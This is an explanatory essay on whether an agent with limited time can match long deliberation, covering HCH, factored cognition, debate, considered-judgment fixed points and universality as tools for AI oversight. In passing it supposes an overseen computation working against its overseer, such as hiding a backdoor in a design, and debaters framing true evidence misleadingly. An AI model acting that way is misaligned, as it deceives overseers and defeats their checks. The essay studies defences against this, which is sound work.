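# Can an AI agent with limited running time reproduce the results of much longer deliberation?

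## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A bounded agent is a human or artificial agent with a fixed limit on its computation, running time or working memory. Many questions would take such an agent far longer to answer than it has. AI safety researchers, borrowing heavily from theoretical computer science, study whether it can still reach the answer that longer thinking would have given. It might get help from copies of itself, written notes, experts who argue in front of it, or training on the results of slower work.

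Suppose an agent runs for fifteen minutes and then stops, keeping only what it wrote down, and it receives a question that would take it a year to answer. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the research non-profit Ought, opens with the same time limit. A person with a computer and fifteen minutes can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but probably cannot describe a field theory with spontaneously broken supersymmetry without already knowing that part of physics. Ought then lets the person delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants, who also get fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. The person can obviously do more with these assistants. If every assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on, it is hard to say what the person could not do.

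The year of thinking in this example is a *long deliberation*, in which the same agent reasons for far longer than it really can, or in the limit with no bound at all. A *run* is one start-to-finish execution of the bounded agent, and a *copy* is another run of the same agent with a different question or different notes. A long deliberation removes only the limits on thinking. It doesn't give the agent perfect knowledge of its environment or the ability to simulate all of it. According to the wiki entry *unbounded analysis*, writers on AI alignment sometimes use "unbounded agent" for an agent that has one of these.

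### Computation, time and memory

A fifteen-minute limit may apply to total computation, elapsed time, subjective time or working memory. Total computation is the number of steps that all the runs perform together. Elapsed time is clock time, while subjective time is the amount of thinking one run does from start to finish. Faster hardware gives an agent more subjective time in the same elapsed time. Working memory is the amount of information one run can consider at once. Increasing one of these quantities need not increase the others. For example, a thousand copies working for an hour perform a thousand times as much computation as one agent does in the same elapsed time.

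A year contains 35,040 quarter-hours. Here is what the agent gets under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Total thinking | Elapsed time | Longest single run (subjective) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, fifteen minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 35,040 copies at once | 1 year | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 35,040 runs in sequence, with notes | 1 year | 1 year | 15 minutes |
| One agent on hardware 1,000 times faster | 1 year | about 9 hours | 1 year |

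Running copies of the agent at the same time works well when a question splits into independent parts, such as searching 35,040 files for one name. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes which tasks can be usefully split as an open problem. Simultaneous copies help little when each step of the reasoning needs the result of the one before. The length of the longest chain of such steps is the serial depth of the reasoning, and adding copies does not by itself shorten it. Runs in sequence can follow a long chain, but everything the agent has learned must fit into its notes, and every run spends part of its quarter-hour reading them. Faster hardware gives one run a full year of subjective time but does not reduce the computation required.

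Limited memory is another problem. Christiano (2016), in *Capability amplification*, asks how copies of a person who has never learned calculus, each lasting one day, could write a very good textbook on general relativity. Perhaps nothing a copy could read or hear in a day would make it understand the theory. The understanding would then have to exist in the group as a whole, although the copies would still somehow have to write each sentence. Christiano suggests giving the copies a large external memory and letting their messages contain pointers into it. This lets the group store much more but does not increase what one copy can understand, and Christiano considers concepts slightly too complicated for any single copy to be the most interesting obstacle.

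### Producing, verifying and predicting an answer

Emulating a long deliberation can mean producing its answer, verifying an answer that someone else supplies, or predicting the answer, and the difference matters for nearly every result in the field. For example, an agent might be asked whether 8,051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. It can produce the answer by trying divisors until it reaches 83. If someone else claims that 83 times 97 is 8,051, it can verify the claim with one multiplication. It can also predict that the answer is probably "yes" before doing any arithmetic, because only about one in nine numbers of that size is prime.

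Verifying an answer, unlike producing one, requires another party who has done the long work. Its attraction is that the agent need not trust that party. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes the hope that a verifier unable to reproduce a computation can still check the resulting claim, given an appropriate protocol. The paper also warns that true evidence can be framed misleadingly, so a guarantee that one claim is correct does not extend to everything else a person comes away believing.

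Prediction requires past cases with known outcomes, and its answers are right only some of the time. For example, an agent that bets that every number near 8,051 is composite can't tell when one of them is prime.

Several theorems about debate, a procedure in which two agents argue opposite sides before a judge, show that a judge with little time can settle extremely hard questions. These theorems are about verification, because the judge relies on powerful debaters and gains no way to find the answers alone.

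### Polynomial time and five classes of problem

Computer scientists define "a little thinking" and "a great deal of thinking" precisely. They sort problems into complexity classes by how the computation required grows with the size of the input, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) explains. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never takes more steps than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, times a constant factor. The number of steps in an exponential-time algorithm may grow like 2ⁿ. For an input of size 100, n³ is a million steps, which a machine doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The same machine would need about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Complexity theorists usually model an agent with limited running time as a polynomial-time algorithm.

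P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. One example is whether a given number is prime, where the input size is the number of digits.

NP is the class in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Sudoku serves as the example in Ya Libnan's *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article: finding the solution can be painstaking, while checking a completed puzzle takes seconds. (The theory concerns grids of any size, since the cost of a nine-by-nine puzzle has no room to grow.)

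PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of counting all the primes with up to n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ candidates, too many to go through in polynomial time. But a program can check them one after another and store only the current candidate, a running total and some scratch work, so it needs little memory however long it runs. They also give the example of simulating a process for exponentially many steps when its state always has a short description, which is a fair model of an agent that thinks for a very long time with little memory.

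EXP is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time, with no separate limit on memory. A typical example is whether a given program stops within 2ⁿ steps. NEXP is to EXP as NP is to P. Every "yes" answer to a question in NEXP has a proof that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The proof may be exponentially long, so an algorithm limited to polynomial time could not read all of it.

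Each of the complexity classes P, NP, PSPACE, EXP and NEXP contains the ones before it. Computer scientists have proved that EXP is strictly larger than P. This means that for some problems, an agent that runs in polynomial time and works alone cannot always match the answers of an exponential-time deliberation. A positive result needs something more, such as an enormous number of copies, an untrusted party who does the work, or a tolerance for error.

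It is not known whether P is smaller than NP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* says the conjecture that it is smaller is often regarded as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. In November 2026 Anthropic, and later the same day OpenAI, released proofs that two classes named VP and VNP differ. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes this result as a central algebraic analogue of the conjecture. A month earlier, OpenAI had claimed an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT, a standard NP problem from logic, takes exponential time. The claimed algorithm is subexponential but not polynomial, so it would not settle P versus NP. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that outside specialists had not yet examined the proof.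 It is therefore safer to say that nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem like 3-SAT than to say that it needs exponential time.

All of this applies to people and AI models only by analogy, as Irving and colleagues say. Complexity classes describe how the resources needed in the worst case grow with problem size n across an infinite family of problems. A single question about physics has no such n, and a person is not a polynomial-time algorithm.

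### Oracles

Many questions people want answered depend on human judgement, which no one can write out as an algorithm. The theory therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but whose workings it cannot inspect. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) models human judgement as a function that takes a question, written as a string of zeros and ones, and returns a single bit. The debaters and the judge are algorithms that may query this function. The aim is a protocol that solves broad classes of problems with few queries.

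In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the algorithm represents a plan or set of instructions in ordinary language, and a query represents asking a person one question. The paper also defines a computation's transcript as the record of the bit the machine writes at each step. A computation of T steps has a transcript of length T, so a judge with much less time than T cannot read all of it.

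In most of these proofs the oracle is right by definition, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the person as a verifier who can make mistakes when carrying out a check. Its guarantees therefore depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out incorrectly, and each application has to supply both rates. Theorems with an infallible oracle don't include these rates, so they have to be measured by experiment.

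An oracle can also set a hard limit on what copies can achieve. Christiano imagines one as a brain that encodes a random yes-or-no function. The only way to learn the function's value for a sequence of bits is to feed the brain that sequence, one bit per second, and get its answer. A fifteen-minute run can take in at most 900 bits, and a year-long run about 31 million. However many fifteen-minute copies there are, they can only guess the value for a sequence of 901 bits. Christiano says that whether this corresponds to a real obstacle depends on what the information is about.

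### Why the question arises in AI oversight

Developers train AI systems partly on human demonstrations and ratings, and people can supply and check many short pieces of work but few long ones. *How to spend a million dollars cleverly*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, contrasts recommending videos, where systems learn from clicks and likes that take seconds, with choosing between technical lectures, where one label might take an expert two hours and cost perhaps $100. Learning whether a scientific paper has stood the test of time takes a decade. The labour needed for one year-long example would produce 35,040 fifteen-minute examples. Ought also prefers short tasks because the only concrete way it knows to turn deliberation into training data is to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts. Some researchers also value short runs as a safety measure.

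The same shortage limits how well people can check an agent's work. Irving and colleagues describe several levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They can't perform a robot's backflip in an unfamiliar body, but they can judge one when they see it. At a higher level, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for them to notice without help. Speed adds to the problem, because human reviewers struggle to keep up with an agent that works faster than they can read (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026). In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the effort of oversight by how much of a debate the judge has to read.

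An agent with limited running time, whether it is the overseer or the system being overseen, can extend its deliberation in several ways. It can divide the question among copies of itself, which may divide it again. In the limiting case, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a person consults copies of themselves who have the same kind of help. The agent can also work in successive runs, each leaving notes for the next. It can judge a debate between agents that have more time or ability than it does. Through distillation, it can become a fast model that directly gives the answers a slower process would reach. It can also predict what a longer line of reasoning would conclude, using cases in which someone completed the reasoning. With any of these methods, the agent must still decide what to think about and for how long, and a system assembled from many short runs may not keep the original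 agent's aims.

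## What the verdict of a very long deliberation would be

A bounded agent reproduces the result of a long deliberation only if it reaches the same answer, so there has to be a fact about what the long deliberation would have concluded. A chess position has a right answer whether or not anyone works it out, and longer thinking is more likely to find it. But "What should this machine do?" may have no right answer apart from what people would think after enough reflection. In that case, the deliberation determines which answer is right, so someone has to specify which deliberation is meant.

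### A goal defined by centuries of reflection

*Indirect normativity*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses that name for attempts to specify an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealized conditions. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea as a formula. Let w be a possible world and U(w) a number for how good it is. Then

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealized process of reflection.

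A powerful AI with this goal would choose the action it expects to give the highest U. The formula doesn't specify the idealized process, but Christiano (2012) proposed one in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* outlines the construction in two steps, which are to make a mathematical model of a single human brain and then to specify an environment in which that brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. U is whatever utility function (a rule that gives each world a number) the brain comes up with.

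The definition is precise, but nobody could compute U by carrying it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count those primes, but the prime number theorem gives an excellent estimate of n without anyone having to find one. The hope is that an AI could likewise estimate U without simulating the centuries, though there is no comparable theorem about human reflection. Christiano later said that an AI capable of gaining power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition. He was also concerned, though less so, that hypothetical people living so differently from real ones might reach bad conclusions.

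Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, the proposal was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI. Part of its appeal is that it lets people in the real world put off the philosophy and deal with more urgent dangers, while the simulated person takes their time working out what is good.

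### A few days of thought and an oracle

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaces the centuries of deliberation with a few days. A person spends those days on a question, using reasoning, programs, experiments and conversations as they like. They can also ask an oracle any other question and immediately get their own considered judgment about it, which is what they would have written after a few days with that question and the same oracle.

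This sounds circular, and Christiano deals with that by writing it as an equation. Questions and answers are computer files of at most one gigabyte. J, which serves as the oracle, is a function that takes a question and returns an answer. Rᴶ returns the person's own answers when they are free to call J. If J = Rᴶ, then J reflects the person's considered judgment, because another few days of thinking with J's help would change none of its answers.

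Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided that J may answer at random. Randomness is needed because someone could ask the oracle a yes-or-no question and always give the opposite of its answer. Neither a definite "yes" nor a definite "no" would then solve the equation. An oracle that answers "yes" with probability one half does solve it, since the opposite answer is also "yes" with probability one half.

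A person with this oracle could play perfect chess. To find out whether White can win from some position, they list White's moves and ask the oracle whether any of the resulting positions is winning for White. The person recognises checkmates directly, so the oracle's answers become correct first for positions near the end of the game and then for earlier ones (draws need some extra care). The person can find the result of any program that needs no more than a gigabyte of memory in the same way, by advancing it one step and asking the oracle for the result of the rest. The computation can be of any length, even though nobody thinks for more than a few days at a stretch.

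However, the equation may have more than one solution. Someone who passes every question to the oracle unchanged and copies out the reply will satisfy J = Rᴶ whatever the oracle returns. Christiano describes a worse case, in which reading an answer V, which he calls a "virus", leads the person to answer their own question with V. An oracle that always returned V would then count as their considered judgment. He thinks this case is unlikely, because people can answer some questions directly and can check their reasoning in enormous detail. If checking were not enough, he would focus on sets of questions in which every chain of sub-questions ends.

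He also asks whether the person is capable enough for the process to help. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and Christiano says his own would not be reasonable if he had only a few seconds per question. He thinks there is a good chance that the process would help an adult with a few days, who knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the answer. This threshold is a guess, and the agent's fifteen minutes fall between those few seconds and few days.

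Christiano also sketches how a very good prediction algorithm could replace the oracle. It would answer 99% of questions by predicting what the person would have written. For the remaining 1%, the person would work through a training question while consulting the predictor. If the predictions were perfect, the predictor would satisfy J = Rᴶ. Choosing the training questions at random would be a mistake, because nearly all random questions are gibberish, and a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them but wrong about every question that made sense. Christiano proposes having the predictor generate training questions that resemble the ones it has to answer.

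### Is HCH like one person thinking for a long time?

HCH is a simpler form of much the same idea, with copies of the person in place of the oracle. Christiano (2018), in *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in 2016, calls it "our best way to precisely specify" a human's enlightened judgment. He adds that it has plenty of problems but that he knows of nothing better. It shares one of these problems with considered judgment. When a reader asked about "universal answers" that brainwash whoever reads them, Christiano replied that HCH is not uniquely defined if chains of questions never end, and that somebody would have to rule out any bad solution.

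People who write about HCH often describe it as a stand-in for one person thinking for a very long time. In an online forum discussion, one participant saw no reason to expect the two to be similar. Another explained the intuition with the example of buying a house, where the buyer has hundreds of possible cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features to consider. A person with enough time could examine them all. Clones could instead each take one feature of one neighbourhood and pass their findings to other clones who judge whole neighbourhoods, which could then be compared in pairs until one was left. The sceptic replied that this assumes problems can be factored into parts.

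The defenders largely agreed. One said that HCH can be thought of as a human thinking for a long time *if all goes well*, and that nobody knows whether it will. The same defender added that it isn't clear what "a human thinking 10,000 years" means either, and that a person who lived that long might not keep good aims. Another defender called the comparison mostly an intuition pump, and said the argument for safety needs only the claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. The sceptic found this more sensible, but objected that comparing HCH to long thinking suggests a structural equivalence that doesn't exist.

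A rough estimate from the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH* supports the sceptic on this point. A reader asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. If everyone uses all their questions, they do about 1.1 billion days of thinking, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this would be roughly enough to "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could also pass each other pointers to stored information. He said that most people were less optimistic. A student with textbooks covers that ground in several years. So even on Christiano's guess, a day of thinking inside HCH achieves far less than a day in one continuous life. HCH could still be useful, but it would be misleading to describe it as "three million years of thought".

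### Objections to idealized reflection

Even if a person could think for 10,000 years, it isn't obvious that anyone should accept the result. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable, relative to a person, if and because an idealized version of that person would value it. This view explains how people can be wrong about what they value. For example, Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is actually a simple robot with no consciousness. If Alfred knew this, he would stop caring about Doggo's happiness.

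Most versions of the view give the idealized person "full information", and Carlsmith points out how strange such a person would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, for reasons he can't explain to the original Joe. The original would prefer happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or his values may have drifted so far that they are now alien to the original's.

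It is hard to tell whether persuasion has misled or enlightened someone when it involves no mistake of fact or logic. If a fiery speaker convinces someone that two plus two is five, they have plainly gone wrong. But a novel might regularly turn altruists into egoists without making any such mistake. An altruist who hasn't read it may regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it had opened their eyes. One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content was. That test would also count people's attachment to their home towns as brainwashing, though, and it might clear the novel, which may work only because of its content.

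The result may also depend on the path the deliberation takes. Someone who reads the novel before another experience may end up with different values from someone who reads it afterwards, even if both eventually read and experience everything. In ordinary life, a chance meeting can determine which books a person reads and which friends they make, and so what they come to care about. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that longer reflection removes the influence of such accidents.

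Different ways of idealizing a person might also give different results, so somebody has to choose one. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing and finds problems with each. The facts about the world don't determine how much weight a person should give to simple principles relative to strong intuitions. The person's present preferences might settle it, but people are often torn about how they should reflect, and this choice would mean that their present preferences about reflection couldn't be wrong. Their idealized preferences might settle it instead, but that is circular, like saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select.

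Carlsmith thinks that requiring a procedure to approve of itself is far too weak a test. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing, since it led them to pursue paperclips. The equation for considered judgment, J = Rᴶ, has the same problem. It requires only that J survive further reflection with J's help, and the virus V meets that requirement.

There is also no natural place to stop. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, and another ten check every step, one can ask why it wasn't a hundred copies or a billion years. Carlsmith denies that the matter would be settled even if every procedure reached the same conclusion. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self. What he *would*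 value under certain conditions is one more fact he has to decide how to respond to.

There are several possible replies, some of which Carlsmith gives himself. One is that the procedures may converge, so that the order of the books makes little difference in the end. Whether they do is an empirical question, and Carlsmith guesses that individual people's reflection is fairly sensitive to its starting conditions. Another reply is that some disagreement may be tolerable. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, but some people are clearly bald. Similarly, hardly any plausible idealization of Carlsmith would want to spend its resources on eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him however the remaining disagreements were resolved.

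Christiano replied in the comments that "good is what an idealized version of me would judge good" is a useful heuristic but doesn't work as a definition. He thought it helps most when people are too busy fending off catastrophe to reflect properly and can construct a version of themselves that they would trust more. He suggested proceeding by "baby steps", with the person at each step approving the next, instead of leaping to a galaxy-sized brain. He conceded that even the simplest steps involve value judgements, because an early step can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. Carlsmith agreed that a version reached this way was a reasonable one to defer to.

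The baby-steps reply is largely adequate for AI oversight. Carlsmith mainly argues against the claim that some process of reflection *constitutes* what is valuable, and he explicitly sets aside the easier problem of finding a process one would happily trust over one's current self. An overseer with fifteen minutes only has to solve the easier problem, whereas the 2012 proposal requires solving the harder one because it gives the AI a single fixed definition to pursue without reservations.

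### Being better informed than the long computation

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano sets a different target, which doesn't require anyone to know where 10,000 years of thinking would lead. A question-answering system A, such as HCH or a debate, has to be better informed than some other computation C, in the sense that A has all the useful information C has. A doesn't have to reproduce C's output.

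To make this precise, Christiano first needs to say what A and C each believe. We can find out what A believes by asking it. C may be a program that doesn't answer questions, so he allows many ways of attributing beliefs to it. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves which positions it considers good. Or if C outputs 1 when given 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, one can say that C "knows" the number is prime.

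When comparing two sets of beliefs, we can't require the better-informed set to be closer to the truth about everything. Suppose a fair die has landed on 2. Someone who can't see it would put its expected value at 3.5. If they then learn that the number is even, their expected value rises to 4, which is further from the truth even though they have only gained information.

Christiano therefore compares the two from the viewpoint of a third party. E₁ dominates E₂, from the viewpoint E, if

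E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. The symbols mean the following:

- E[X] is the third party's best estimate, or expected value, of X. E₁[X] and E₂[X] are the estimates of the two sides.
- X is any quantity that can't be arbitrarily large, such as tomorrow's rainfall in a town or the truth of a claim (1 if true, 0 if false).
- Φ(E₁, E₂) is a piece of information about what the two sides believe, for example "E₂'s estimate of X is between 1.9 and 2.1".
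- The vertical bar means "given that".

The left-hand expression is the third party's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right-hand expression is what the third party, having learned Φ, expects E₁'s estimate to be. If the two are always equal, the third party trusts E₁ no matter what it learns about both sides' beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that someone tosses three fair coins, and X is the number of heads. E₁ has seen the first two coins, E₂ has seen only the first, and the third party has seen none. If the third party learns that E₂ expects about 2 heads, it can infer that the first coin is heads, so it also expects 2. It expects E₁'s estimate to be 2 on average as well, with 1 for the first coin, 0.5 for the second, which only E₁ has seen, and 0.5 for the third, so the two sides of the equation are equal. If the third party also learns that E₁ expects about 1.5, it can infer that the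 second coin is tails, and it adopts E₁'s estimate over E₂'s.

Now suppose that E₂ has seen the third coin instead of the first. If E₂ expects about 2 heads, the third coin must be heads, so the third party also expects 2. But E₁ hasn't seen that coin, so the third party expects E₁'s estimate to be 1.5. Dominance fails even though E₁ has seen more coins than E₂. For dominance to hold, E₁ must have all the useful information that E₂ has, not just more information overall.

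Christiano calls a property "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and can be established from a finite number of estimates, each known to limited precision. This includes being between 1.9 and 2.1 but excludes being exactly 2. The restriction matters when X depends on what E₁ or E₂ will do, because exact conditions could then produce a paradox of self-reference. Christiano isn't sure that this is exactly the right restriction.

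No fixed system can dominate every computation, since there are always more sophisticated ones. A therefore gets more resources, and perhaps a look at C's workings, as C grows more complex. Christiano calls a family of such systems *ascription universal* if, for every C, the system matched to C dominates every set of beliefs that one could reasonably ascribe to C. He hopes that A needs only modestly more resources than C. For example, HCH with k times the budget might dominate HCH with the original budget, for some constant k greater than 1.

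A universal system would be useful for oversight because C might be working against the overseer. If C designs a computer with a working hidden backdoor, a universal system can identify the backdoor. Universality is also a demanding condition. Suppose that C searches through many simple programs, finds one that labels photographs well, and runs it on a new picture. Even if nobody understands why the program works, its past accuracy is a reason to believe its label for the new picture, and a universal system has to be able to draw the same conclusion.

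Christiano says the biggest source of informality is the word "reasonable". It is not reasonable to ascribe knowledge to a program if the knowledge comes from the ascription itself. Otherwise one could solve chess, ascribe the solution to a program that sorts lists, and object that A knows less about chess than the sorting program. He has no definition that rules this out and relies on examples.

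The dependence on a viewpoint is also a limitation. In the coin example, if the third party has seen that the third coin is heads, it expects 2 heads in total and E₁'s estimate to be 1.5, so E₁ no longer dominates anyone from its viewpoint. To do so, E₁ has to know everything that the third party knows. A debate that Alice judges can't be universal from Christiano's point of view unless he believes that Alice knows everything he does. The same problem arises if the people inside HCH may read only short messages for safety, because they can no longer use some of what they know. One would have to evaluate the system from an equally restricted viewpoint and then explain why that is good enough. Christiano thinks that a better definition would replace the viewpoint with a notion of justified belief, which philosophers have long tried to supply without enough success for this purpose.

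A viewpoint also limits what universality can guarantee. Universality gives the third party reason not to expect C to outwit A, but C could still do so through a lucky guess. Universality also doesn't answer Carlsmith. The equation requires a quantity X to estimate, and no such quantity exists if nothing settles whether the mirrors are better than the puppies. One could define X as the verdict of some idealized process, but that again raises the question of which process to use.

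It is unknown whether any system is ascription universal. Christiano doubts that HCH or debate would be universal if the people in them had to deal with arbitrary inputs, and he thinks none of his suggestions for practical versions is plausible without some additional mechanism. He is fairly hopeful about computations that reason their way to better methods, since a universal system could follow the reasoning. He worries more about programs that work without any argument a person could follow to explain why.

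## Dividing one long deliberation among many short-lived copies

HCH is a definition of a person's enlightened judgement, but it also describes a way of working. People sit in a tree, each works briefly on one small piece, and nobody has to know the whole. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* builds the tree from a person H who can work for fifteen minutes. Let f(x, n) be a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to H. Then

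f(x, n) = H(x, H limited to n calls).

In words, H receives the task and may call on further copies of H, who may do the same, until the tree has used up its n calls. HCH is this process with no limit on n. Ought cares about finite n because it wants to build real systems. It would like a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of computation is enough, but it offers no proof that this holds.

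### How a question passes through the tree

In Ought's example, a copy receives the question "What is 351 × 5,019?" The question appears at the top of a workspace, a page with room for sub-questions, their answers and a reply. The copy can reply at once or write sub-questions, such as "What is 300 × 5,019?" Each sub-question goes to a new copy in a fresh workspace. The new copy knows nothing about the original question and may split the sub-question again. When the answers 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019 come back, the first copy adds them, replies "1,761,669" and ends its run.

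The first copy has to wait for those answers. If its clock kept running, the whole tree would have to finish within the first copy's fifteen minutes, so the thought experiment assumes that answers come back instantly. Real people take time to answer, and Ought considers several ways to handle this. Pausing the clock would give the person waiting extra time to think. Having each person write a simple program in advance for combining the answers would restrict what they can do with them. Ought prefers to pause the clock and hand the workspace to a different worker after each answer. The new worker knows what the previous one was thinking only from the notes.

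Ought also gives each workspace a budget of calls. A copy decides how much of that budget each sub-question may use and gets back whatever is unused.

Multiplication can be split up by a rule taught at school. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* describes a harder case, in which a copy has to prove a mathematical conjecture. The copy can't prove it but sees that it would follow from three smaller results, or lemmas, A, B and C, and asks about each. The copy who receives A can't prove it either, and asks about lemmas Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who receives Aa finds a proof and returns it. The copy working on A reads the answers about its three lemmas, then either reaches a conclusion or asks about something else. The commenter adds that copies in different branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times because they can't see each other's work. A system that stored every answer and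 reused it when the question came up again would avoid much of this repetition.

### Choosing among 4,000 neighbourhoods

The house-buying example shows how the tree helps when a question splits well. Suppose the buyer has 4,000 neighbourhoods to choose from and cares about 20 features of each, and every run lasts ten minutes. The top copy splits the list in half, asks two copies for the best neighbourhood in each half, and compares the two winners. Those copies do the same with their halves. A copy with only one neighbourhood on its list asks 20 others to examine one feature each, then writes a summary.

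| Stage | Runs | Total work | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine one feature of one neighbourhood | 80,000 | 13,333 hours | 10 minutes |
| Summarize one neighbourhood | 4,000 | 667 hours | 10 minutes |
| Compare two neighbourhoods | 3,999 | 667 hours | 120 minutes |
| Whole tree | 87,999 | about 14,700 hours | about 140 minutes |

The table ignores the few seconds it takes to split a list. Each comparison eliminates one neighbourhood, so narrowing 4,000 to one takes 3,999 comparisons. These take 12 rounds because each round halves the number of candidates.

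One person would need more than seven years of full-time work to do all this. Extra copies would not shorten the 140 minutes, because the 14 rounds have to happen one after another. If a copy could compare four neighbourhoods in one run, six rounds of comparison would be enough and the whole search would take 80 minutes, but each copy would have to read and weigh four summaries in ten minutes.

The example works because the buyer already knows which 20 features matter, and because a short summary contains everything needed for later comparisons. A real buyer may discover at the fortieth neighbourhood that traffic noise bothers them much more than they expected, and then think differently about the previous thirty-nine. In the tree, the copy that makes this discovery is looking at one feature of one neighbourhood, and its run is nearly over. It can mention the noise in its answer, but the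 copies working elsewhere never see that answer. The top copy could repeat the search with a better list of features, but that would take another 14,700 hours.

Ought's remedy uses less computation and keeps every workspace open after its first reply. If a copy later changes a question or an answer, the system marks the workspaces that depend on it as out of date, and further copies revise them. The system then needs a way to choose which workspace to revise next, because each copy sees only one workspace and can't choose alone.

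### Short messages and lasting exchanges

In the version of HCH described so far, called *weak HCH*, copies send short messages up and down the tree, and every sub-question gets one answer. Weak HCH fails at some very simple tasks. For example, it cannot sort a list of a million items, because the list would not fit into the message to the first copy.

*Strong HCH* adds pointers and lasting exchanges. A pointer is a label in a message that stands for some data. A copy asked "What is #1 × #2?" can open #1 and see the number 300, or pass #1 on without opening it. To summarize a book, a copy can read the first few sentences, which come with a pointer to the rest. In the house search, the top copy can ask for the best neighbourhood "in #1", where #1 is the first half of the list, without reading 2,000 names.

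In a lasting exchange, a copy can ask follow-up questions. Ought's scheme creates an agent labeled @1. Sending it a message produces an answer and a new label, @2, for the agent as it is after the exchange. The copy can continue with @2, or go back to @1 and ask something else, as if the first exchange had never happened. This would let a copy have an assistant study some material once and then ask it many separate questions. Nobody can rewind a real person, so Ought would again use different workers, who read the stored workspace. They would get everything the assistant wrote down, but not the understanding it gained from studying.

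Some accounts of strong HCH also include a memory that all the copies share. Christiano came to use "HCH" for the strong version, while many other writers use it for the weak one.

With pointers, the tree can carry out any computation. Ought argues this using a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each copy can carry out one step and only needs to see the current position on the tape. Theorists have also worked out which complexity classes of problems a tree of polynomial-time copies can solve.

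Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, wrote Affable, a program that records how a person splits up questions and reuses the steps. He used it to evaluate two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. Ought (2018) reports that the steps he took were enough for Affable to evaluate every other expression without further help, including some whose evaluation never finishes. The steps can be reused because a decision made without opening a pointer applies equally well to any content the pointer might hide.

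However, Elkins was spelling out a method he already knew for evaluating such expressions. The Turing machine argument also assumes that a method is already available. If someone hands the copies a program that is brilliant at physics, they can run it one step at a time and produce brilliant physics without understanding any of it. But that doesn't explain where the program would come from. The universality of the tree shows that the way it passes information around doesn't put any answer out of reach. It doesn't show whether the copies would find the answer by their own judgement, which is what people want to know about HCH.

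### Several solutions to one definition

HCH is defined in terms of itself, so like the equation for considered judgment, J = Rᴶ, its definition may have more than one solution, or *fixed point*. Here too, if the person passes every question on unchanged, any set of answers is a solution. A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* asked how the chain of questions ever ends, since if the real person consults the machine, so does every simulated person.

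The usual reply is to make the tree finite. Suppose that every question comes with a budget, which is a whole number, and that a sub-question must have a smaller budget than the question it came from. Then:

- A₀(q) is the person's answer to the question q with no help.
- A₁(q) is the person's answer when they can put questions to A₀.
- A_b(q) is the person's answer when they can put questions to any of A₀, A₁, …, A_{b−1}.

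If the person always reacts the same way to the same material, there is only one possible A₀, so there is only one possible A₁, and so on for every budget. The person who always passes the question on now gets A₀, their own unaided answer. Other versions cut off sub-questions with some fixed probability.

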